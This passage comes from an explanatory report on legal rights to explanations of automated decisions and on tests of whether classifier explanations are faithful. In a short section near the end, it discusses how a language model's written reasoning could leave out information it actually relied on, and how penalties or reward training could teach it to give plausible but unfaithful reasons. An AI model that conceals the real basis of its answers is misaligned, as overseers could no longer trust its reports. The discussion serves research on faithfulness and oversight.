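It was also unclear who counts as making the decision. In Germany, lenders accepted or refused customers using scores calculated by a credit agency called SCHUFA. SCHUFA could argue that the lender made the decision, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated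 decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (Mondaq, *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*). Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

This matters for medicine because a doctor nearly always decides what to do with a classifier's score. If she weighs the score against other evidence, the decision is not solely automated, and the patient has no right under these articles to an explanation of the score. If she almost always follows it, the patient could argue that she draws strongly on it. But the SCHUFA case concerned contracts, so it does not settle how much a doctor can rely on a score before the decision counts as solely automated.

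### What the Court accepted as an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court explained what people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, but the authority responsible for enforcing that judgment decided Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

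CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive:

- the personal data used
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation.

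The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision works and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The explanation is meant to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, which is the first of the moral grounds above.

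The Court held that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough to explain a decision, because neither is concise and intelligible. A printout of a network's weights would therefore not be enough. But a company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse for giving no explanation. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an account of the extent to which a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

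Trade secrets do not automatically override the right either. If a company says that an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access in such cases.

A defendant cannot simply rely on this ruling. The GDPR does not apply when police and criminal courts process data to investigate, prosecute or punish crimes. A 2016 directive applies instead, and its right of access does not mention the logic involved.

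### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires their makers to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires effective oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, are aware of the danger of relying on it too much and are free to override it. Both articles concern doctors, judges and other users, and neither requires a particular explanation method.

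*Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's current text, entitles a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on a system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person believes that these effects have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can apply when a judge or official makes the final choice.

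But Article 86 covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include certain tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, tools that help courts apply the law, and systems for prioritising emergency patients. Most medical image classifiers are high-risk because they are medical devices, which fall under Annex I instead. Article 86 therefore gives patients no right to an explanation when their hospital uses an ordinary chest X-ray classifier.

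In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Who benefits | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14, Annex III systems | Users such as judges and officials | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 13 and 14, medical devices and other Annex I products | Users such as doctors | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |
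| Article 86 | People affected by Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, not postponed |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendment left in place the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which governs Article 86. The right may still have no practical effect in December 2026, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The Act also exempts systems that were on the market before the new rules apply, unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

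The amendment could also weaken the duties for medical devices. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where Articles 9 to 15, which include the rules on transparency and human oversight, may apply less strictly because other product law gives equal protection.

Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the CJEU's reasoning about meaningful information should also guide the interpretation of Article 86. It calls for official guidelines under which an explanation would let people recognise breaches of the law, including poor data and missing human oversight. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025), in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, also look to GDPR cases for guidance because the AI Act leaves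 many legal questions open.

### American law

In the best-known American case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant got much less. Wisconsin had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The scores put him at high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The main obstacle was secrecy rather than complexity, since COMPAS is not a deep classifier.

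The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check his questionnaire answers and criminal record, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It did not require the company to reveal how COMPAS weighted the answers. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that a score may not be the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that some studies have raised concerns about how the tool classifies minority offenders.

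Checking the inputs can reveal a wrong conviction in the file, but not a shortcut or an unfair weight in the model. The warnings caution the judge but do not explain to Loomis why he got a high score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The CJEU later took the opposite approach to secrecy, requiring a company to show the protected information at least to a court or authority. The Loomis decision is binding only in Wisconsin, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

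For medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mainly addresses manufacturers. Its June 2024 guiding principles, published with the Canadian and British regulators, describe transparency as communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". A manufacturer can therefore be transparent in this sense without explaining individual outputs. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance recommends that labelling describe the model's inputs and outputs, the data behind it, its performance and its limitations. Both documents are recommendations, and neither gives patients a right to an explanation.

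Explanations do affect how American law treats some other medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain programs that advise doctors do not count as medical devices if a doctor can independently review the basis for the recommendation. Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, however well its makers explain it. American law on image classifiers is therefore closer to London's position, because regulators review evidence of performance.

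### Which explanations would meet the Court's standard?

The CJEU set the most detailed of these standards, but it did not assess heatmaps, Shapley values or concept scores in either case. The table applies the court's test to the main kinds of explanation, assuming that the GDPR covers the decision.

| Explanation | Would it probably be enough? |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | No, not by itself |
| List of Shapley values | Yes, if someone puts the main factors into plain words |
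| Counterfactual | Yes for records, but rarely for images |
| Concept scores | Yes, if the scores mean what their names suggest |

A heatmap is concise, but it doesn't show what the classifier detected in the bright area, so it gives the patient no principle to dispute. A radiologist could interpret the heatmap in words, but that would only be a guess about the classifier.

Shapley values are better suited to records, because each number belongs to a named entry, but they still need to be put into plain words. The Austrian court found the claim of "equal weighting" insufficient, and a list of decimals would probably be insufficient too. A usable explanation might tell an applicant that two unpaid bills lowered her score most, followed by her short time at her address. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also give different explanations of the same score, and the Court's phrase "actually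 applied" does not determine which method a company should use.

Counterfactuals fit the Court's own suggestion best. They are also unusually easy to verify, since an authority with access to the classifier can change the entry and see whether the result changes. But several counterfactuals may be true of the same decision. A lender could tell an applicant that a higher income would have changed the result without mentioning that a different postcode would have too. The explanation would be correct but would hide the fact she could use in a discrimination complaint. A single counterfactual is therefore more likely to satisfy someone who wants to do better next time than someone who wants to contest the decision.

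Concept scores come closest to stating principles. In the mole example, the patient could learn that the classifier counted an irregular border as strong evidence of melanoma, and her doctor could point out that the border was smooth. This explanation covers only the step from concepts to diagnosis, but the Court does not require every step to be explained. The greater risk is that a score labelled "irregular border" also reflects other information, in which case the explanation misdescribes the principle the classifier applied.

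Article 86 of the AI Act requires a deployer to explain the system's role in the decision, for example whether a judge merely saw the score or followed it. None of these methods provides that information because it lies outside the classifier, so people have to supply it.

### The missing test of faithfulness

The words "actually applied" imply that an explanation has to be faithful, but the CJEU did not say how to measure faithfulness, how large an error is acceptable or who must run the tests. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to check that the decision rested on the information she received. The CJEU answered by discussing her right to check her personal data and repeating the general standard. It did not adopt the expert's proposal for a list of comparable scores. The person affected therefore has to trust the explanation, although an authority or court can inspect the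 system.

The other rules are no more specific, and none sets a minimum level of faithfulness. Article 86 requires clear and meaningful explanations, Article 14 requires that users can interpret outputs correctly, and the FDA's principles mention a model's logic only where it is available. Most of the CJEU's requirements concern form, and a vision-language model can easily write a concise and intelligible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

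CK had grounds for suspicion because Dun & Bradstreet sent her an excellent score after the phone company had refused her for poor credit. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent a low score with a plausible but false list of reasons, she would have had no way to notice that the reasons were false.

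## Do post-hoc explanations report what the classifier computed?

CK could not check the reasons Dun & Bradstreet gave her because she could not run its system. An engineer or authority with access to a classifier can test an explanation by changing the input and seeing how the score changes. If an explanation attributes a pneumonia flag mainly to a hospital mark, removing the mark should lower the score more than removing anything else.

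Researchers have built many measures of faithfulness on this idea, and the measures often give conflicting results. Several post-hoc methods clearly respond to what a classifier has learned. But none does well on every measure, and the results depend heavily on choices that readers of the explanation rarely see.

### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, software ranks the parts of an image by their attributions and removes them one at a time, starting with the most important. It runs the classifier after each removal. If the ranking is right, the score falls quickly, so a smaller area under the curve of scores is better. With K parts, and f(x_k) as the score after the first k removals, the area is:

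area = (1/K) Σ_k [f(x_(k−1)) + f(x_k)] / 2

In the earlier example, a pneumonia classifier gave a score of 0.90 to an X-ray with a lung opacity (A) and a hospital mark (B). It gave 0.40 with only the opacity, 0.50 with only the mark, and 0.10 with neither.

| Order of removal | Scores | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Mark B, then opacity A | 0.90, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Opacity A, then mark B | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.50 |

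Ranking the mark first gives the smaller area, so it is the more faithful ranking by this test. It also matches the order of the Shapley values, 0.45 for the mark and 0.35 for the opacity. A radiologist would prefer a heatmap that was brightest on the opacity, but that heatmap would do worse on the test.

An insertion test runs in the opposite direction. The software starts with everything removed and puts the parts back in order of importance, so a larger area is better. Putting the mark back first gives 0.50, and putting the opacity back first gives 0.45. A third measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages how far the score has fallen after each removal:

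AOPC = (1/K) Σ_k [f(x) − f(x_k)]

Here a higher value is better, and the mark-first ranking wins again with 0.65 against 0.60.

All three measures check only the order of the parts. An explanation that assigned 0.79 to the mark and 0.01 to the opacity would score as well as the Shapley values, but a doctor reading it would wrongly conclude that the classifier had ignored the lung.

### Images that no scanner would produce

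As with Shapley values, software has to fill the gap left by a removed region, for example with black, grey or a blur. If a grey square covers part of a lung, the score may fall because the image is unusual, even if the square hides no evidence. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, acknowledge that deletion tests tend to produce implausible images. They filled each removed region with a blurred copy of itself to keep the images closer to real ones.

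The problem can also favour some methods over others. The test may remove thousands of scattered dots for a method that scores single pixels, but only a few connected areas for Grad-CAM. If the classifier's score falls faster with the dots, that may be because speckled images disrupt the network more. Removing random dots and random areas of the same size would show how much of each fall comes from the damage alone.

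Another remedy is to retrain the network. Researchers replace the top-ranked parts of every training and test image with grey squares, then train a new network on the altered training images, so grey squares are a normal part of its training data. If the new network is much less accurate than the original, the removed parts contained information that the new network needed.

However, the new network is different from the classifier that the hospital uses. Suppose the original relied on the hospital mark, and that hospital's images are also slightly darker than others. Without the mark, the new network can use the darkness and be just as accurate, which would wrongly suggest that the original did not rely on the mark. Removing the mark can also add a clue. If the software greys out a corner only on one hospital's X-rays, the grey corner identifies the hospital just as reliably as the mark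 did.

### What counts as absent

The choice of filling affects explanations as well as the tests of them. Suppose the scores in the example came from filling each gap with plain grey, and an engineer instead fills the gaps with the matching area from other patients' X-rays. Many of those X-rays also carry the hospital mark, so filling the gap where the mark was removed often puts a mark back.

| | Grey filling | Filling from other X-rays |
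|---|---|---|
| Score with neither region | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Score with opacity A only | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Score with mark B only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score with both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of A | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of B | 0.45 | 0.20 |

With the new filling, the opacity adds 0.40 and the mark adds 0.20, whichever comes first. The opacity now ranks above the mark, although the classifier and the X-ray have not changed. An engineer who saw only the second explanation might well miss the shortcut.

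We can't use a deletion test to choose between the two explanations, because each ranking does better with the filling used to compute it. With the new filling, removing the opacity first gives an area of 0.55 and removing the mark first gives 0.65. Both sets of Shapley values are correct, but the first compares the X-ray with a blank one and the second compares it with those of other patients. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless the baseline is given, and an engineer looking for hospital marks needs a baseline without them.

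### Randomising the weights

A simpler test is whether an explanation depends on the classifier at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map of what it learned should change a great deal. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images. If a saliency map of a CT scan looked the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

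Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces crisp, attractive maps. These maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using a neural network.

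Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, because the formula multiplies the slopes by the pixel values. But the pattern of positive and negative credits lost nearly all resemblance to the original as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking only at the map's brightness could have mistaken the randomized network's map for a genuine explanation.

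Later work has weakened the case for ranking methods by this test. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images partly explains the failures. If an image contains only one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps are then correct. They built tasks in which the correct map was known. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for other networks. They concluded that the test may be too easy to pass to distinguish between methods.

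Binder and colleagues found a different problem. Guided Backpropagation does badly when researchers randomise the weights, but in their deletion tests it clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. One reason lies in how researchers measure whether two maps A and B differ. A common measure of similarity, SSIM, includes this factor:

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. The maps then count as very different, and a method that produces nothing but noise passes with top marks. Gradient maps are often noisy, which helps them on this test.

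The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If they do not respond to the plain background of a photograph, no later layer can either, so a faithful map should stay dark there. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one of these, ResNet-34, the scores before and after were still clearly correlated.

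Part of the original finding still holds despite the criticism. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. An engineer should be suspicious of a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network, at least on a task where the two ought to differ, though a map that changes may still be wrong.

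### Stability

Two nearly identical patients should usually get similar explanations. Researchers measure this by adding a little random noise ε to each input x_i and recording how far the explanation E moves, averaged over N cases:

R = (1/N) Σ_i ‖E(x_i) − E(x_i + ε)‖₁

The bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes in all the attributions, so a lower value is better. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues calculated this measure for four sets of patient records in *Explainability in action* (2026). LIME's attributions changed by 0.04 to 0.07 on average, and SHAP's by at most about 0.01. They added the same noise to every entry, including those coded as whole numbers, so the altered records do not reflect realistic differences between patients.

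An explanation can easily be stable without being faithful. A program that drew the same heatmap for every patient would have a perfect R of zero. A faithful explanation may also change if the classifier itself responds differently to the altered input. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) found that heatmaps of mammograms changed notably with the X-ray dose and the rotation of the image, while the model's accuracy stayed stable. That suggests a fault in the heatmaps but doesn't prove one, because a network can reach the same answer in a different way.

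A harder problem is that when a hospital retrains its classifier, the explanations may change even though the accuracy does not, and the new explanations may be correct. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are correlated. The reason is the Rashomon effect, in which equally accurate models rely on different features. If the images have both a mark and a darker tone, one trained network may rely on the mark and another on the tone. A faithful ranking then has to change from one network to the next. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one of them, unless it does not place either feature above the other.

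### Overlap with experts' outlines

Many medical studies test heatmaps by comparing them with areas that experts have outlined. Software turns the heatmap into a region X by keeping only the brighter part, and compares it with the expert's region A:

IoU = |X ∩ A| / |X ∪ A|

The intersection over union (IoU) of a heatmap and an expert's outline is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A looser measure, the hit rate, counts how often the brightest point of the heatmap lies inside the outline. Neither involves running the classifier on altered inputs, so both measure plausibility. If a classifier relies on a hospital mark, a heatmap that correctly shows this would have an IoU of about zero.

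The best-known comparison of this kind, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021), tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and other radiologists drew a second set to measure human agreement. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outlines (IoU) was on average 27% lower than the second group's, and its hit rate was 29% lower.

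The average covers large differences between findings. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 76% below the radiologists', but for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 56% above. The 2022 journal version reports that the gap was largest for small findings and those with complex shapes. This is partly to be expected, because Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid of cells over the X-ray.

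The classifier recognised devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the classifier used other parts of the image, or it used the device and Grad-CAM failed to show it. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the method is at fault. Their study gives doctors good reason not to use heatmaps to locate disease, but it cannot show whether the heatmaps reflected what the classifier computed.

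### An impossibility theorem

The most far-reaching theoretical criticism concerns SHAP and Integrated Gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers all methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each entry, each entry's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

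A post-hoc explanation can give an input the same credit in two classifiers that respond to it differently. In an invented case with a single blood test, the patient's value is 6 and the baseline is 0. Both classifiers give a risk score of 0.20 at the baseline and 0.70 for the patient. Any complete method, meaning one whose credits add up to the difference between these scores, must give the blood test a credit of 0.50 in both. The first classifier's score rises steadily from 0 to 6 and keeps rising. The second's rises to 0.90 at a value of 4 and is falling by the time it reaches 0.70 at 6. Lowering the patient's value slightly would therefore reduce the score in the first classifier and increase it in the second.

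The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone wants to know from the attribution alone whether a classifier behaves in one way or another near a particular patient, for example whether its score rises or falls with an entry. Sensitivity is the rate at which her rule recognises one behaviour, and specificity is the rate at which it recognises the other, each taken for the worst possible model. Then for every rule:

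sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The result depends on two conditions. First, the question covers some range of values around the patient, and the baseline must include values outside that range, as it nearly always does. Second, the family of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way near the patient and vary freely elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and attributions describe them correctly. Plain gradients are also reliable for questions about a small enough change.

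The guarantee fails in the worst case, but training might never produce the functions that break it. Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks on eight datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising an entry by up to 10% of its range would increase the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that entry at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on both. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weak evidence about explanations that credit whole regions.

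A Shapley value is still a correct measure of an average effect relative to a baseline, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what a small change would do. A company that used Shapley values to tell someone like CK which change in her data would have altered the result could mislead her. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the entry and running the classifier again, many times if necessary.

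### How much methods and measures disagree

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest comparison of heatmap methods. It scored 17 methods with 20 measures of faithfulness, stability and simplicity, on several networks and on data including retinal scans and 3D medical images. Which methods scored well often depended on the measure. On images, Integrated Gradients ranked 5th of 17 by insertion and 14th by deletion, although the two tests rest on the same idea. For four of the methods, only about 27% of cases showed clearly better agreement between the measures than random rankings would.

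Klein and colleagues recommend starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from the data. This avoids having to pick one baseline, though the result still depends on which images the data contain. Even this method ranked from 1st to 11th on images, depending on the measure of faithfulness. Klein and colleagues also compared the methods only with each other and did not examine how faithful any of them is in absolute terms, so the top-ranked method could still be too unreliable for a hospital.

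*Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) found a similar conflict between plausibility and faithfulness. Costa da Silva trained three networks to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, compared heatmaps with pathologists' outlines on 2,847 small image patches, and ran deletion and insertion tests. The IoU figures below are for the most accurate network, and the AOPC figures are averages over all three.

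| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU) | Faithfulness (AOPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged over three ways of dividing the image | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME with square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SHAP ranked first on faithfulness but third on agreement with pathologists. A hospital that chose its method by asking pathologists which maps looked right would have picked Grad-CAM++. SHAP's lead may be partly due to the deletion test, because its maps are the most fine-grained and deleting scattered pixels can disrupt a network.

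The study is weak evidence for exact rankings. It has one author and uses one benchmark, and its overlap figures cover only patches that the network classified correctly. Its statistics also conflict, because the confidence intervals for Grad-CAM++ and SHAP on overlap are far apart, yet the difference is reported as not significant (p = 0.12), which is hard to believe with so many patches.

Costa da Silva suggests showing pathologists the areas where at least two methods agree and treating those areas as the most trustworthy. Agreement is somewhat reassuring, but methods can share a fault. Several of the maps Adebayo and colleagues examined looked alike because they all followed the edges in the picture.

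Explanations of a classifier's output can disagree on patients' records, even though every entry has a name and software can change it cleanly. Qureshi and colleagues compared the five entries that LIME and SHAP ranked highest for the same model and patient. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.66 on a diabetes dataset but only 0.08 on a diabetic retinopathy dataset. On the retinopathy dataset, LIME's simple model gave the same class as the classifier for only 54% of patients, so a doctor reading LIME's explanations would often have seen reasons for the opposite answer.

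SHAP, by contrast, had perfect fidelity, calculated as one minus the difference between the classifier's score and the score rebuilt from the explanation. This result was guaranteed because Qureshi and colleagues explained a random forest, and for such models their version of SHAP always adds up exactly to the classifier's score. Perfect fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the credits are right. In the pneumonia example, both sets of Shapley values add up to 0.90 (0.10 + 0.35 + 0.45 and 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.20), although they rank the opacity and the mark in opposite orders. The study also shows that explanation methods can disagree about models that are not deep networks.

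Lago and colleagues, who work at the FDA but do not speak for it, propose a framework for testing explanations in medical imaging. It checks them for consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, and only methods that pass all three are tested for usefulness with doctors. They tried the first three steps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network to see how the output changes, did better on plausibility and fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the feature maps.

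The order of the steps is a mistake if the purpose is to find faults in a classifier. When a classifier relies on a hospital mark, a faithful heatmap highlights the mark and looks implausible, so someone following the framework could reject it before testing its fidelity. Lago and colleagues recognise that faithful explanations of flawed classifiers can be implausible, and their framework is meant for doctors rather than developers. But if a manufacturer drops every method that produces odd-looking maps, doctors will be left with the methods that are worst at revealing faults. Testing fidelity first would avoid this.

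### Reasons written by general-purpose models

When a general-purpose model classifies a scan and gives a reason in words, there are no attributions to rank, but the same kind of experiment still works. An engineer can add a hospital mark to an X-ray and ask again. If the answer changes from "normal" to "pneumonia" and the written reason mentions only haze in the lung, the reason omits the mark that changed the answer. Lotfinia and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they swapped the X-rays. A hospital could run such a test on a commercial product because it doesn't require access to the model's weights. The test can show that a reason is false, but a reason that passes a few such tests may still omit something that nobody thought to vary.

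Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than a reason written afterwards, because the model already has the reasoning in its input when it produces the answer. But the model can use information that it never writes down, and training could make this more common. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a hospital mark, the model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the mark or by using it without mentioning it.

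Training a model with rewards could cause the same problem. If radiologists reward a model for reasons that sound clinically correct, it may learn to write such reasons regardless of what its answer depends on. The reasons would become more plausible and perhaps less faithful. Developers should therefore test faithfulness again after any training that scores the written reasons.

Ideally, researchers would check a written reason against the network's internal computation, but nobody can read that computation directly. A tool that translated the computation into text would be another explanation method, so its faithfulness would need testing too.

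### What would settle the question

Most of the tests so far have no correct answer to compare the explanations with. Researchers can get one by building classifiers whose reasons they already know, as Yona and Greenfeld did with their pairs of photographs. Lago and colleagues suggest applying explanation methods to a transparent model, such as a decision tree, whose reasoning anyone can read. They also point out that synthetic mammograms can show the same breast with and without a lesion, which avoids the grey squares.

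To test convincingly whether explanations reveal medical shortcuts, researchers could add a mark to X-rays in several training sets. The mark would predict pneumonia in half of the sets and appear at random in the other half. The researchers would train a classifier on each set, then add and remove the mark to confirm which classifiers rely on it. People who did not know the results would try to identify those classifiers using only the explanations. The classifiers trained with random marks are essential because, without them, a method that highlights every mark would look perfect. The shortcuts would also have to vary in strength and visibility, since detecting a bright metal token is no evidence that a method can detect a slight darkening of the image.

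Even a study like this would not give each method a single grade, because different users need explanations to be accurate about different things.

| Use | What the explanation must get right | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A developer looks for shortcuts | Which features the classifier relies on across many patients | Plant shortcuts, then count those found and the false alarms |
| A doctor checks one flag | Which part of this X-ray raised the score | Replace that part with realistic healthy tissue, and compare the fall in the score with that for other parts |
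| An applicant contests a refusal | Whether a different entry would have changed the result | Change the entry and run the classifier again |

Each test also needs a stated baseline and a pass mark fixed in advance. Lago and colleagues leave pass marks to each application, and the CJEU set none. A method that finds nine out of ten planted shortcuts would be valuable to a developer, who can confirm each one with an experiment, but the same error rate would be much harder to accept in the reasons a court gives a defendant, who cannot run the experiment. The test is enough to answer the applicant's question, so the company could report the result and leave out the attribution.

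## Do interpretable designs lose accuracy, and do their parts mean what their labels say?

A model that is interpretable by design doesn't need a separate explanation, which could misdescribe it. But this is little help if the model misses much more disease than an ordinary network, or if a score labelled "irregular border" measures something else. The two problems are connected, because a model can become more accurate when its concept scores contain information not covered by their labels.

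### Tables

Readable models usually lose little accuracy on data in tables, such as patients' records. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, says that most methods predict about equally well on such data. On general benchmarks, the neural network in *XNNTab* (2025), which has readable internal features, matched every standard black box on two datasets and fell slightly below the best ones on another. On intensive care records, the additive network of Agarwal and colleagues did about as well as a deep network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) notes that there is little guidance on how readable methods compare, so a hospital may still have to try several.

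The 2021 survey makes the same claim for images, citing Chen and colleagues' prototype network and Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck among its evidence. But *NEURO-GUARD* (2025), which proposes a rival design, says that concept bottlenecks often perform worse than ordinary networks.

### Eleven sets of retinal photographs

In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two networks in the same way to detect diabetic retinopathy, including its mildest stage. One was ResNet-50, an ordinary network. The other, a sparse BagNet, scores small overlapping patches of a retinal photograph separately and averages the scores, so a map of the patch scores shows exactly what the output was computed from. The team tested both networks on images from the same source as the training data and on ten external datasets.

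| Test images | AUROC, sparse BagNet | AUROC, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (6,956 images) | 0.904 | 0.935 |
| DDR, China (12,513) | 0.926 | 0.963 |
| APTOS, India (3,662) | 0.995 | 0.972 |
| Messidor-2, France (1,744) | 0.876 | 0.925 |
| Average of all ten external sets | 0.914 | 0.911 |

Djoumessi and colleagues call the two networks comparable, and the average across the ten external datasets supports them. But that average gives a dataset of 89 images as much weight as one of 12,513. ResNet-50 did better on six of the ten. On DDR, the largest, the BagNet detected 66.9% of the 6,248 images with disease and ResNet-50 detected 80.0%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The BagNet therefore missed about 800 more images with disease, which would matter a great deal to a screening programme.

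The design suits early retinopathy because the first lesions are tiny and local. Djoumessi and colleagues warn that its explanations may be worse for advanced disease, where lesions cover large parts of the retina. Like other heatmaps, its map shows where the evidence is but not what the network detected there.

### AsymMirai and Mirai

Mirai is a deep network that predicts from mammograms whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) tested what Mirai relied on by replacing the images of one breast with mirror images of the other. Mirai then consistently predicted low risk, even when the images showed lesions that needed attention. This suggested that it relied on differences between the breasts.

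AsymMirai is a simpler model built around that idea. It uses the same kind of image network as Mirai, but replaces the complex later layers with a comparison of matching places in the left and right breast. The largest difference in each view determines the risk score, and a box on the mammogram shows where it is.

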